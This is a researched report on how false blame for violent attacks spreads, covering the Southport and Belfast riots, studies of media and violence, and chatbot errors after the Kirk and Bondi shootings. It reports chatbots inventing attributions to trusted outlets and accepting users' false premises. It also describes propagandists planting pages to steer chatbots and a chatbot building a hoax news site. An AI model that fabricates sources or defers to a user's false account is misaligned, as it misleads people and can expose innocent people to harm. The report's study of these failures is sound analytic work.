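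The police acted quickly, but their news also helped, because a white British driver gave nobody a reason to attack migrants. Fast disclosure can correct a false claim, but it cannot calm people who are angry about accurate information. In Belfast, the police also released information about the suspect within a day, and Newswav's *Police issue appeal to trace men linked to ‘serious disorder’ in Belfast* describes the violence as starting after they revealed that he was an asylum seeker.

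The three cases show that an anti-immigrant riot can start without a false claim about the attacker, and that such a claim is not enough on its own to start one. But they don't rule out that the false claim helped cause the riot at Southport.

The attacks also differed in too many other ways to isolate the effect of the false claim. The Southport victims were young children, the Belfast stabbing was on video, and nobody died at the Liverpool parade. By the time of the parade, courts had sent hundreds of people to prison for the 2024 riots, which may have deterred others from rioting. The Belfast riots came a week after protesters clashed with police in Southampton over a different killing, so some people were already angry.

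Research on a larger number of crimes supports the view that violence can follow an attack without a false claim about who carried it out. In *Hate Crime in the Wake of Terror Attacks* (2014), Hanes and Machin found that hate crimes against Asian and Arab people in England rose after the September 11 attacks and again after the London bombings of July 2005. People correctly identified the attackers as Islamist extremists in both cases but still blamed others who had no part in the attacks.

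### What the police inspectors found

The most detailed official account of what caused the 2024 riots comes from HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police forces in England and Wales. In May 2025 it reported finding no conclusive evidence that any group had planned and coordinated the disorder. Its summary, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder*, said that those who incited the violence were mostly disaffected individuals, influencers or groups, not criminal gangs or extremists. Most participants lived locally. It described the causes as "complex" and said that the speed and volume of online content had made the disorder spread further.

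The inspectors thought that neither organised extremists nor deliberate disinformation, which some people had blamed, was a sufficient explanation. According to Norfolk PCC's *Norfolk’s Police and Crime Commissioner (PCC) response to inspections* (2025), they listed social deprivation, austerity and the economic downturn, government decisions on migration and asylum, and falling trust in the police among the main reasons. They also criticised the police for rating the national threat of disorder as "low". There had been warnings, including disorder at asylum hotels in 2023, according to Rowe's account of the inspectors' first report in *Midsummer riots report*.

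Commentators soon used these findings to play down the role of misinformation. The Spectator's *The state's Southport narrative is crumbling* (2025), an opinion article in a conservative magazine, argued that the inspectors had demolished the government's story of far-right thugs whipped up online. The article is right that the inspectors found little sign of central organisation, and it quotes their finding that participants were aged from 11 to 81 and that few had previous convictions for disorder. But a rumour can contribute to a riot that nobody organised. Rowe's *Report on police response to summer riots* quotes the same inspectors as writing that online content had "served as a call to arms for large groups of disillusioned people". In their annual report, HMICFRS's *State of Policing 2024–25*, they went further and said that misinformation and disinformation had "played a major role"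 in spreading the disorder.

These statements are compatible if one separates the start of the riots from their spread. Poverty and distrust may help explain why some towns had riots and others did not, but they had existed for years, so they do not explain why the riots began in the last week of July. The inspectors said the murders had triggered them. But the murders and the rumour came within hours of each other, so their effects are very hard to tell apart.

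The inspectors also had better evidence about the police than about the rioters. They interviewed more than 330 people from across the police service and examined over 700 documents, but their published list of evidence includes no interviews with rioters. They recommended that police forces routinely question suspects and offenders in a structured way after disorder. The Home Affairs Committee had concluded a month earlier that it was unclear how far misinformation specifically had driven the violence.

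In January 2025 the Children's Commissioner for England, Rachel de Souza, published interviews with 14 children charged over the riots. Many talked about curiosity, excitement and dislike of the police, and few said they were there because of false claims or far-right politics. Fourteen children cannot represent the roughly 1,800 people arrested, and anyone facing court has reason to sound thoughtless rather than hateful. Still, their answers suggest that people in a riot do not all share the motive of those who started it.

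### Studies of media and violence

Economists have tried to establish cause and effect by studying larger numbers of cases. They usually look for a chance difference in how much places were exposed to a website or radio station, then compare the violence in those places.

In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany from 2015 to early 2017. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the Facebook page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party, and estimated how many people in each municipality used that page. In weeks with more such posts, attacks rose more in places with more AfD Facebook users. Facebook might not have caused this pattern, because the same news could have prompted both the posts and the attacks, and those places could have been more hostile to refugees. But the link largely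 disappeared during major outages of Facebook or the local internet. An outage cuts people off from Facebook without changing how they feel about refugees, so the result suggests that Facebook itself contributed.

The best-known number from this research is less certain. Taub and Fisher of The New York Times reported in 2018, from an early version of the paper, that attacks were about 50% more common where Facebook use was well above the national average (by one standard deviation). Critics objected that the researchers had no direct figures for Facebook use and had estimated it partly from people active on the Facebook page of Nutella, the chocolate spread. Places with heavy Facebook use may also differ in other ways. The outage result answers much of this second objection, but it depends on a small part of the data because major outages are rare and short. An internet outage also stops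 people from reading other websites and arranging to meet online, so it is hard to say that the posts' content was responsible.

*Social Media and Xenophobia* (2019), by Leonardo Bursztyn, Georgy Egorov and colleagues, examines how the social network VK affected hate crime in Russia. VK's founder, Pavel Durov, studied at Saint Petersburg State University, and many of the first users were fellow students. Cities that happened to send more students there in Durov's years therefore adopted VK earlier than cities that sent them a few years before or after. The researchers compared hate crimes in these cities. In the most nationalist ones, judging by votes for a nationalist party in 2003, 10% more VK users led to roughly a fifth more ethnic hate crimes. In the least nationalist cities, they found no increase. The effect was stronger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that VK helped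 like-minded people find each other.

The Russian hate crime figures came from an organisation that relied heavily on news and other public reports. If VK made crimes easier to discover, part of the increase could come from more reporting. But more reporting would not easily explain why the increase appeared only in nationalist cities.

The most famous study is of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, in which Hutu extremists and their followers killed at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM encouraged the killing. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby. In *Propaganda and Conflict* (2014), David Yanagizawa-Drott compared how many people in each village were later prosecuted for taking part. He attributed about 51,000 perpetrators, or roughly 10% of the participation in the violence, to the station. Much of its effect on organised militias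 came from villages influencing their neighbours.

Others doubt that the radio mattered this much. Scott Straus interviewed convicted perpetrators for a 2007 article, and most said that other people had recruited them face to face. He concluded that broadcasts had emboldened extremists and set off some particular attacks, but had not been a main cause of the genocide. In *Did Radio RTLM Really Contribute Meaningfully to the Rwandan Genocide?* (2018), Gordon Danning challenged Yanagizawa-Drott's later estimate directly, mainly because it measured where people could receive the station, not who listened to it. Many Rwandans had no radio, and what historians know about listening habits does not closely match a map of the signal. But people who did not listen could hear about broadcasts from those who did, and perpetrators may not know, or admit, what influenced them. The 10% figure is best treated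 as a disputed estimate.

None of these studies measured the effect of a single false attribution. They measured exposure to a social network, a party's posts or a station's whole output, which mixed lies with true reports, insults, threats and practical instructions. RTLM did spread an unproven attribution when it blamed Tutsi rebels and Belgians for shooting down the president's plane just before the genocide, and historians still dispute who did it. But the comparison of villages cannot separate the effect of that accusation from the effect of the station's other broadcasts. The studies make it plausible that media can increase violence where hostility already exists, but they cannot be used to estimate the effect of the name "Ali-Al-Shakati".

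### Trigger or justification

Researchers disagree about how rumours affect crowds. On one view, a rumour is a trigger, and people who believe that a Muslim asylum seeker has murdered children do something they would not otherwise have done. The psychologist Stephan Lewandowsky takes this view of Southport in Computer Weekly's *Misinformation runs deeper than social media*, calling the link between the false information and the rioters' actions "so unique and precise that it's very difficult to deny". The claim that the attacker was a Muslim was the only thing connecting a stabbing at a dance class to the mosque that rioters attacked.

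On the other view, the rumour gives people who were already inclined to violence a justification for it. Donald Horowitz compared about 150 riots for *The Deadly Ethnic Riot* (2001) and found that people regularly spread rumours that the future victims were planning or had committed terrible aggression, such as poisoning the water supply. These stories made an attack look like self-defence. Crowds had little interest in checking them, because the rumours supported what many members already wanted to do.

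The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier makes a related argument in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020): people often say they believe a rumour without behaving as though it were true. In 2016, many Americans claimed to believe that a Washington pizzeria was holding abused children captive. Almost all of them did nothing, and some left the restaurant bad reviews online. Mercier concludes that rumours seldom lead people to act unless they already wanted to. But one man took the rumour literally and fired a rifle inside the restaurant, so a rumour can endanger people even when almost everyone who believes it does nothing.

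Belfast fits the second view best. The Irish Times' *Belfast latest* (2026) cites a Guardian report that a volunteer group had been warning the police for eight months about anti-immigration activists who were circulating addresses. Rioters later attacked some of those properties. CBS News' *List of Belfast addresses said to be immigrant homes circulated online* (2026) reports that a list of supposed immigrant homes also circulated during the riots. It is unclear whether the people who shared the addresses also lit the fires, but somebody had picked out the targets long before the stabbing gave rioters a reason to attack them.

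The Indian lynchings fit the trigger view much better. The villagers in Rainpada had no known quarrel with the five travellers they killed. General suspicion of outsiders surely made the kidnapping rumour easier to believe, but it is hard to see why anyone would have beaten them to death without the rumour. The attack on the teashop in Mandalay also fits this view. Hostility to Muslims was widespread in Myanmar, but the crowd chose that shop that evening because a false story had named it.

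Southport lies somewhere between these cases. Two facts suggest that many people did not depend on the false story, but both have limits as evidence. The organisers of the London protest had their plans ready before the first riot began, although they had already had a day to hear the rumour. Associated Press notes that protesters went on targeting migrants and Muslims after the police had said the suspect was born in Wales, but false reports go on influencing people after a correction. Full Fact's *What role did misinformation play in riots after the Southport stabbings?* (2024) reports the view of Andrew Chadwick, a professor of political communication, that the rumour was important but part of "a very complicated mix of different ingredients".

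The two views are also partly compatible. If people need a justification before they will attack a mosque, a rumour that gives them one is part of the cause. Horowitz himself thought that rumours drew in people who would normally hold back, and strengthened those in a crowd who wanted the most extreme action.

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter used a simple model to show how much can depend on one such person. He imagined 100 people in a square. One will start a riot whatever the others do. The second will join once one person is rioting, the third once two are, and so on up to the last, who will join only when 99 others have. All 100 end up rioting. But if the second person instead waits for two others, the first person smashes a window, nobody joins in, and there is no riot, although the two crowds are almost identical.

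If a false claim had made that one cautious person slightly bolder, it would have caused the whole riot, even if the other 99 had never heard it. In interviews, the rioters would then mostly mention boredom, excitement and friends who were already there, much as the Children's Commissioner found. The model therefore shows that asking what most rioters believed cannot settle whether the rumour mattered. Real crowds are messier, and the model is not evidence that anything like this happened in Southport.

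On the available evidence, the false story probably helped to make the Southport mosque the first target and brought some people there who would otherwise have stayed away. It is uncertain whether England would have had riots that week without it. The Belfast case makes it more plausible that the murders alone could have led to some riots. The attacker's parents were immigrants, and hostile commentators would have found that out.

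The causal link is clearest when a false claim blames one named person. Many people in Britain disliked Muslims or migrants before July 2024, but hardly any of the strangers who abused Benjamin Cohen after the Bondi Junction stabbings can have heard of him before he was falsely blamed. Some of them were antisemites who would have found another Jewish target, but they would not have abused Cohen without the false claim.

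## What chatbots have said after attacks, and why they err

On September 10, 2025, a gunman shot dead the conservative activist Charlie Kirk at a university in Utah. While the gunman was still at large, the chatbot Grok posted on X that he was Michael Mallinson, a registered Democrat in Utah, and wrongly credited this to CNN and the New York Times. The real Mallinson was a 77-year-old retired Canadian banker who lived in Toronto. *False AI 'fact-checks' stir online chaos after Kirk assassination*, a report by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, quotes him as "shocked" by the thousands of posts that called him the culprit.

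CBS News found ten Grok posts that misidentified the suspect before Utah's governor named the man in custody, Tyler Robinson, on Friday, September 12. Grok eventually posted that it had been wrong, but by then the wrong man's name and face were circulating across X. It is unclear how many people learned the name from Grok rather than from other users. The name belonged to a real person whom strangers could look up, unlike the invented "Ali-Al-Shakati" in Southport.

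Google made a similar mistake about Hunter Kozak, who asked Kirk the last question before the shooting, in front of a crowd. On Thursday evening, people who searched for Kozak's name could see an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above Google's search results, that identified him as the person of interest the FBI was seeking. News pages that evening probably mentioned both Kozak and the unnamed suspect, and the software seems to have confused the two. The error was gone by Friday morning.

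Other answers denied that anyone had killed Kirk, which is also a false attribution. CBS News counted a dozen posts from the day after the shooting in which Grok described him as alive. Grok called a real video of the shooting a "meme edit" and said Kirk was "fine and active as ever". An X bot run by the AI search company Perplexity called the shooting a "hypothetical scenario".

Grok also produced "enhanced" versions of the blurry photographs the FBI had released. AI tools sharpen a picture by guessing the missing detail, and Stockwell notes that some of these versions changed the suspect's facial structure and shirt. A sheriff's office in Utah reposted one, then warned that AI appeared to have altered it. Reddit users had wrongly identified Sunil Tripathi from a genuine FBI photograph, and a face guessed by AI could lead people to someone who does not even resemble the real suspect.

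X did not answer CBS News's questions. Perplexity replied that it "never claims to be 100% accurate" and removed its bot from X. Google said its systems might have misread web pages or missed some context because the news was changing so fast.

### Bondi Beach, December 2025

After the Bondi Beach shooting, Grok gave several incompatible accounts of Ahmed Al Ahmed, who had taken a gun from one of the attackers. It told some users that he was an attacker himself. According to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, one Grok post described the verified clip of the struggle as an old video of a man climbing a palm tree. Another identified a picture of Al Ahmed as an Israeli hostage held by Hamas, and cited CNN. Grok also attributed a different scene from the attack to a cyclone, and corrected this only after a user pressed it to look again. When AFP asked for comment, Grok's developer,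 xAI, sent an automatic reply that read "Legacy Media Lies".

Grok also misjudged whether pictures were real. It labelled a genuine photograph of a survivor with blood on his face "staged" or "fake". It also treated a deepfake (a realistic AI-made fake) of the attack as authentic, according to The Independent's *Experts urge Ofcom to probe AI's role in fake news*. If its developers had made it more likely to flag images as fake, it might have caught the deepfake, but it would probably have rejected more genuine photographs too.

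Most of these errors denied a rescuer credit or a victim sympathy, without accusing anyone of the shooting. But a claim that an attack was staged leads people to ask who staged it. A deepfake that appeared to show the same survivor faking his injuries had more than ten million views, and Stockwell reports that it fed a conspiracy theory blaming Israeli intelligence.

### Wars, and the cases from 2026

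Chatbots have also misidentified footage of wars. Stockwell reports that during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025, Grok mistook an old video of an airport in Sudan for an Indian missile strike on a Pakistani airbase. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches using screenshots from misleading videos, some supposedly of the same conflict. Google's AI summaries failed to recognise that anything was wrong with at least ten of the clips.

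Such errors continued in 2026. Over five months, Full Fact recorded 39 major errors in chatbots' answers, including false claims that footage came from Iran or Israel. Some chatbots later answered the same questions correctly. Full Fact had asked about fakes and false claims already in circulation, so its count does not show how often chatbots are wrong about the news in general.

Chatbots also got an important case right. In June 2026 Russia shelled a historic monastery in Kyiv, and pro-Kremlin accounts blamed Ukraine. In mid-July the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested six chatbots. One question was why Ukraine had bombed the monastery, and all six pointed out that it rested on a false claim, according to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). By the time of the test, weeks after the shelling, reliable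 reports were easy to find.

### Whether violence has followed

None of the reports on these cases describes a physical attack that followed a chatbot's false statement. The worst documented harm to an individual is the many accusations made against Mallinson. *Incident 1205* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists him and Kirk's family among those harmed but mentions no violence. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation After Charlie Kirk Assassination* (2025) classifies the episode as harm to communities through misinformation.

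This is weak evidence that chatbots are safe. Most people talk to chatbots in private, so a false answer leaves no public trace unless the user shares it. If a man threatened his neighbour because of something a chatbot told him, reporters would learn of the chatbot's role only if he told someone. There has also been little time for such a case to occur. X users have been able to tag Grok into public conversations only since March 2025, months after the Southport riots.

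### The Turing Institute's 15 crises

The broadest collection of cases comes from CETaS, the Alan Turing Institute centre that also studied the Liverpool parade attack. *Adding Fuel to the Fire*, which it published in February 2026, identified at least 15 major crises between July 2024 and December 2025 in which what CETaS calls AI information threats played a role. Horton (2026), in *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation*, explains that the researchers reviewed existing studies, interviewed 25 experts and simulated a security incident.

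This does not mean that chatbots made 15 crises worse. The main tactics Horton lists are deepfakes, networks of automated accounts, and "data poisoning", which means planting false material in the sources that AI systems learn from. Stockwell, of CETaS, gave about nine examples in his article. They include AI-generated songs urging people to "hunt down" groups linked to the Southport attacker, and fake videos of missile strikes that both sides shared during the 2025 war between Israel and Iran. Only two of the examples, the accusation after Kirk's death and the airport in Sudan, concern something a chatbot stated, and both involve Grok.

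The Independent mentions two more errors from the report itself, both also by Grok. One is the Bondi deepfake. In the other, Grok wrongly dismissed a Metropolitan Police video of a London protest as fake, and its claim drew two million views.

The report also presents Channel3Now, the website that published the invented name of the Southport attacker, as a case of AI misinformation. Its owners set up the site through a service that advertised AI-generated content as a source of passive income, and AI repackaged articles to make them look more credible. Even if the site published the name before anyone on X did, it used AI to produce news cheaply, not to answer questions.

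The researchers counted any crisis in which AI played some role in the misinformation, a criterion that is easy to meet. Their list shows that AI-made material now regularly accompanies attacks and other crises, but it gives little indication of how much that material changes what people do, since a song can call for violence without anyone acting on it.

### How a wrong answer comes about

A chatbot's language model learns from text collected before a certain date, so it has no information about an attack that happened two hours ago. If someone asks who carried out the attack and the chatbot answers without searching, it gives the answer its training makes most likely. Nearly everything written about Charlie Kirk before September 10 described a living man, which may be why two chatbots described him as alive. S. Shyam Sundar, who directs a centre on responsible AI at Penn State University,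 told CBS News that these systems answer based on what is likely, "not based on fact checking".

Most chatbots therefore search the web before answering. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It tested six AI models with web search on, using multiple-choice questions written from BBC articles published the same day. Without search, accuracy on the questions about the US and Canada fell by 31 to 46 percentage points. The models still got more than half of these questions right, partly because many news stories concern people and disputes that were already in their training data.

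Searching also causes most of the remaining mistakes. Suzgun and colleagues had three AI models, one of them among the six tested, sort 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the chatbot had found nothing useful. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right topic that gave different details. For example, a BBC article in Hindi reported that Indians make up 7% of the world's merchant sailors, but the models answered from English-language sources that put the figure at 10–12%. When the models did find the right page, they almost always read it correctly.

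The right page existed in these tests, but in the first hours after an attack there may be no page that correctly names the attacker, so the search returns guesses instead. The most widely shared guesses are the easiest to find, but wide sharing means that many people reacted to a claim, not that anyone checked it.

Some errors arise when the model combines what it has found into a single answer. In about 5% of the wrong answers, it attached a fact to the wrong person, place or organisation, as Google's summary apparently did with Kozak. In about 2%, it dropped or misapplied a qualifier, for instance by treating a proposed law as already enacted. These shares are small, but the BBC's articles were carefully written and the questions were about settled facts. Posts about an attack are full of words like "reportedly" and "unconfirmed", and an answer that leaves them out presents a rumour about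 someone as fact.

A chatbot's answer may also credit a trusted source with a claim that source never made, as Grok did with CNN after both the Kirk and the Bondi shootings. News articles usually say where their information comes from, so a model that has learned to write like them will probably name a source even when it has none. Real links are not a reliable sign of accuracy either. In tests by Suzgun and colleagues, models that cited sources more often were not significantly more accurate, although six models are too few to settle the point. NPR cites a Washington University in St. Louis study which found that the linked pages did not support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

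Chatbots could avoid many of these errors by abstaining, but they now do so less often. NewsGuard regularly asks the leading chatbots about false claims in the news. They gave no real answer 31% of the time in August 2024 but always answered a year later, according to NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025). Search increased both the share of replies that repeated the false claim, from 18% to 35%, and the share that correctly rejected it, from about 51% to 65%. The 51% and 65% figures are inferred from the other shares, since NewsGuard sorts every reply into one of three groups.

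Some researchers think explanations like this one put too much weight on missing facts. EU DisinfoLab, an organisation that studies disinformation, advertised a webinar on an audit that asked nine leading models about the 2011 Norway attacks, whose facts have been settled for years. According to the announcement, the models condemned the violence but then lent credibility to the ideology behind it. If the finding holds up, better retrieval would not fix this problem. But the audit concerns how chatbots discuss an attacker's ideas, so missing facts remain the more likely explanation when chatbots name the wrong attacker.

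### The invented hero of Bondi Beach

Startup Daily's *How AI played a central role in spreading misinformation* (2025) traces one of Grok's errors after the Bondi shooting to a website called The Daily, registered on the day of the attack, Sunday, December 14. The site's address resembled that of a real Australian news outlet. It had two articles, and its supposed journalists appeared nowhere else online. The error concerned a rescuer, not a culprit, but a false accusation could spread the same way.

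One of the articles claimed that a 43-year-old IT professional called Edward Crabtree had disarmed the gunman. The man who did so was Ahmed Al Ahmed, a Muslim born in Syria. The article included made-up quotations from the prime minister and placed a former police commissioner at a press conference as if she still held the job. Two AI-detection tools rated the text as probably machine-written, though such tools make mistakes. A link to the article was on X by 21:46, less than three hours after the attack began.

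At 00:20 Nathan Ruser, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, posted that Crabtree was an AI-generated invention. Five minutes later, Grok replied to a user that Crabtree had "heroically disarmed a gunman" and had pinned the attacker down until the police came. The hoax article contained the same false detail about pinning him down. Grok gave no link, but the match strongly suggests that its answer came from the article or from posts that copied it.

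The way people asked made the error more likely. One user told others that the hero was Crabtree, then asked Grok who Edward Crabtree was. Journalists covering the real rescuer had no reason to mention Crabtree, so a search for the name would turn up mainly the hoax and posts repeating it. The first warning was only minutes old.

For about an hour, Grok's replies to several people named Crabtree as the hero. Its replies then became uncertain about which of the two men it was, and later described the Crabtree story as fake news from a new website. But as late as 04:00, some still presented the story as fact. A chatbot generally writes each reply separately, so correcting one answer does not correct the others or prevent the same mistake in the next conversation.

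Grok's false answers probably had not travelled far, according to the article. Most people seemed to be asking Grok to back up something they already believed, and other sources of misinformation about the attack were much bigger. But the hoax was easy to make. In a test for the article, a commercial chatbot picked a news event, invented a contrary version and built a website around it, all in five minutes.

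### Leading questions and planted pages

Suzgun and colleagues tested how models answer questions that contain a mistake. They altered one detail in each of 100 questions about real news from the US and Canada, and added an option saying that there was not enough information to answer. For example, the BBC had described the group of nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, but the altered question asked who was in the group of six survivors. One of the options was the description of the dead, which a model that only matched words would choose.

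Accuracy on the altered questions ranged from 19% to 70%, although the same models scored 88% to 96% on ordinary questions from the same days. GPT-5, which OpenAI used in ChatGPT, failed to flag the false detail 64% of the time. Suzgun and colleagues think the models treat the user's version of events as fact and then look for information that fits it. People who ask about an attack often start from a rumour, so their questions may well contain similar errors. But the researchers wrote these questions to be hard, so the results do not show how often chatbots fail ordinary users.

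| Model | Correct on ordinary questions | Correct on questions with a false detail | False details flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | About 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

Chatbots resist some false premises better than others. For *Just Asking Questions* (2025), FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues asked chatbots about nine conspiracy theories in November 2024, as a casually curious user might. Some of the questions were leading, such as why the CIA had killed President Kennedy. The chatbots' safeguards varied widely by product and by theory, and companies seemed to have taken particular care over national traumas such as the September 11 attacks. Companies can prepare for theories like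 these because they have circulated for years, but they cannot write safeguards in advance for a rumour that has just started.

Propagandists also publish pages in the hope that chatbots will pick them up, a practice some researchers call "LLM grooming". The best-known example is the Pravda network, a large group of pro-Russian websites. In a NewsGuard audit, ten chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33% of the time, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 968*. Euronews (2025) describes a planted story falsely claiming that the speaker of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated it as fact, and several linked to Pravda sites.

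Alyukov and colleagues (2025) found a much smaller effect in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*. When they asked four chatbots about Russian disinformation, only 5% of the answers repeated it. About 8% cited websites linked to the Kremlin, mostly on topics that reliable outlets had hardly covered. They concluded that gaps in coverage explain the problem better than deliberate manipulation does. During an unfolding attack, the two explanations can both apply, because there is little reliable coverage and someone can deliberately fill the gap, as Crabtree's inventor did with a single new website.

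### How often chatbots get the news wrong

Published error rates range from about 5% to 45%, mainly because researchers have measured different things. The lowest come from Suzgun and colleagues, who asked chatbots 2,100 questions in six languages over 14 days in February 2026. The best models got about 95% right. All the models did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79%, compared with 89–91% in the other languages. Accuracy also depended on the question format. On one day in April, the models averaged 87% when they chose from a list of answers and about 70% when they answered the same questions freely.

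NewsGuard's figures are higher because it asks only about claims already known to be false. Dataconomy's *AI chatbots spread false info in 1 of 3 responses* (2025) explains that NewsGuard puts ten such claims to each chatbot in three ways: as a neutral question, as a leading question, and as a request from someone who wants to spread the claim. In January 2026, the latest month with an overall rate on NewsGuard's public pages, 11 leading chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28% of the time, according to its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026).

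That figure does not mean that a person who asks about the news has a 28% chance of getting a false answer, because every question was about a falsehood and a third were written as if by a propagandist. The results also vary a lot depending on which ten claims are chosen. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) reports a failure rate, counting refusals as failures, of 40% in June 2025 and 25% in July. The rate rose to 35% in August.

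In October 2025 the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, the largest study in which journalists judged chatbots' answers. Staff from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed about 3,000 answers to questions about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, but many of these problems concerned sources, such as missing or misleading attributions. They found major problems with accuracy in 20%, which is the relevant figure for cases in which a chatbot wrongly names someone as a killer.

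NPR and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions about false stories from Russia, China and Iran and put them to chatbots and search engines. The chatbots correctly debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. Abu-Fadel (2026) reports in *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* that 12 of 180 chatbot answers did not challenge the story at all, compared with 18 of 120 pages of search results. Most of the other failures were answers that mixed true and false information. The test favored the search engines, because a page of results passed if it had one accurate and relevant link. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses still gave useful context.

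The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse than either. Google's summaries debunked most of the false stories, but those in Microsoft's Bing usually failed to. People see these summaries without choosing to consult a chatbot. Microsoft said it encourages users to check the sources, and Bing no longer shows a summary for the failed questions that NPR sent to Microsoft.

### Which systems do better, and whether they are improving

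No chatbot did best in every test. In NewsGuard's August 2025 audit, Claude repeated 10% of the false claims, Gemini 17% and Perplexity 46%, Euronews reports. Each chatbot was given ten claims, each worded three ways, so Claude's 10% represents only three of 30 answers. In the test by Suzgun and colleagues, the two Gemini models and Grok were more accurate than Claude. Gemini had by far the most problems in the broadcasters' study, largely because of its sourcing, but that study tested versions from mid-2025.

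Grok made most of the known chatbot errors after attacks, yet Grok 4 was nearly the most accurate model on ordinary questions and the most accurate on those with a false detail. One reason for the discrepancy may be that journalists can search Grok's public replies on X, whereas only the user sees ChatGPT's mistakes. The researchers also tested Grok 4 through xAI's developer interface, in February 2026, and the version that replies to posts on X may work differently. The known errors are therefore weak evidence of whether Grok errs more often than its rivals, though its errors do reach more people at once.

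Chatbots have become much better at finding facts that someone has already reported. On an earlier test built from weekly news quizzes, the best systems scored about 60% in 2022 and just over 80% in 2024. The 95% on same-day news comes from a different test, but it is still a large improvement. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) argues that accuracy has not improved, but much of its evidence is from 2025, including the NewsGuard rate of 35%. Its oldest figures come from a test of how well AI search tools could trace news excerpts to their sources, which is a different skill.

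Evidence of progress in resisting false claims is weaker. NewsGuard's rate of more than 28% in January 2026 was lower than in August 2025 but well above the 18% of August 2024, when chatbots still declined many questions. The NPR results are more encouraging but come from one test with 30 questions.

None of these studies tested chatbots in the hours just after an attack, when nobody yet knew the facts. Suzgun and colleagues used facts that the BBC had already published, and NewsGuard used claims that it could already prove false. The closest evidence comes from Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and colleagues, who studied false stories with little reliable coverage. Abu-Fadel reports that models rejected 93% of the stories that at least one certified fact-checker had addressed, but only 76% of those that none had. Rumours just after an attack belong to the second group, because fact-checkers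 have not yet addressed them.

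## Whether AI makes false blame travel faster and further

People can already spread false blame quickly and widely without AI. In July 2024, before X users could call a chatbot into a conversation, the false name "Ali-Al-Shakati" spread across the site within hours. AI therefore makes things worse only if it adds to that speed or reach. The two effects need separate answers because a chatbot can reply within minutes and still reach hardly anyone.

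### Why a few hours matter

Suppose the views of a false claim double every *d* hours until an authoritative denial stops the spread. If the denial comes after *T* hours, the views will have multiplied by 2^(*T*/*d*). For example, a claim that starts with 1,000 views and doubles every three hours has 4,000 after six hours and 16,000 after twelve. The table gives the multiplier for illustrative doubling times.

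| Correction delay | Doubling every hour | Doubling every 3 hours | Doubling every 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 8 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 6 hours | 64 | 4 | 2 |
| 12 hours | 4,096 | 16 | 4 |

In this model, issuing the denial one doubling time earlier halves the total views, however long the delay was. Faster sharing does more damage the longer the delay. If views double every hour instead of every three hours, there are four times as many after three hours and 256 times as many after twelve. AI could therefore increase the total by starting the rumour earlier or speeding up its growth, and could reduce it by getting the denial out sooner.

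The Southport case allows a rough check. ISD counted more than 30,000 mentions of the false name about 22 hours after the first known post, which amounts to about 15 doublings, or one every hour and a half. Growth at that rate cannot last, because a single mention would become more than four billion after two days.

Real rumours also grow in jumps. Loucaides reports in *Inside the far-right disinformation networks that fuelled the UK riots* that an X account with 2.8 million followers repeated the name on the day of the attack. One such post can add more views in a few minutes than hours of sharing between friends. Growth later slows because fewer interested people are left who have not seen the rumour. The UK Parliament committee that investigated the riots cites an estimate of 155 million impressions on X for false or unfounded claims about the attacker between July 29 and August 9. Another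 estimate puts the first 24 hours at about 27 million. If the two estimates cover similar posts, that leaves about 12 million a day for the rest of the period. The doubling model therefore describes at most the first hours.

It also assumes, too optimistically, that a denial ends the spread. Loucaides found that after the riots some people still believed the attacker was an undocumented Muslim immigrant and thought the identity the police had released was part of a cover-up.

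### Whether chatbots speed up the rumour or the correction

Chatbots rarely make the first false claim, because someone usually has to prompt them. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) analysed 169,137 exchanges in which X users tagged Grok between March and May 2025. About 80% of the requests were replies in existing conversations, and the median request came 5.2 hours after the conversation began. By then a rumour about an attack can be well established. In Southport, the false name given to the attacker appeared about five hours after the stabbings, and the claim that he was a migrant appeared even earlier.

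Grok answers a median of 2.7 minutes after someone asks, so a chatbot can endorse a rumour long before a journalist has checked it. But people can vouch for a false story almost as quickly. In Southport, an activist announced that he had "confirmed" the LinkedIn post 13 minutes after it began to circulate widely. Most of the time between a post and Grok's answer passes before anyone asks, so an instant answer would hardly shorten it.

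AI could also speed up corrections. X's own system, Community Notes, lets volunteers attach a note to a misleading post and shows it to everyone once people who usually disagree have rated it helpful. Among posts that users asked Grok about, the median time before the first such note appeared was 21 hours, and the large majority never got one. During the 2024 riots, only about one in a thousand posts by five prominent accounts that had shared harmful or misleading material carried a note, according to research cited by the UK Parliament committee.

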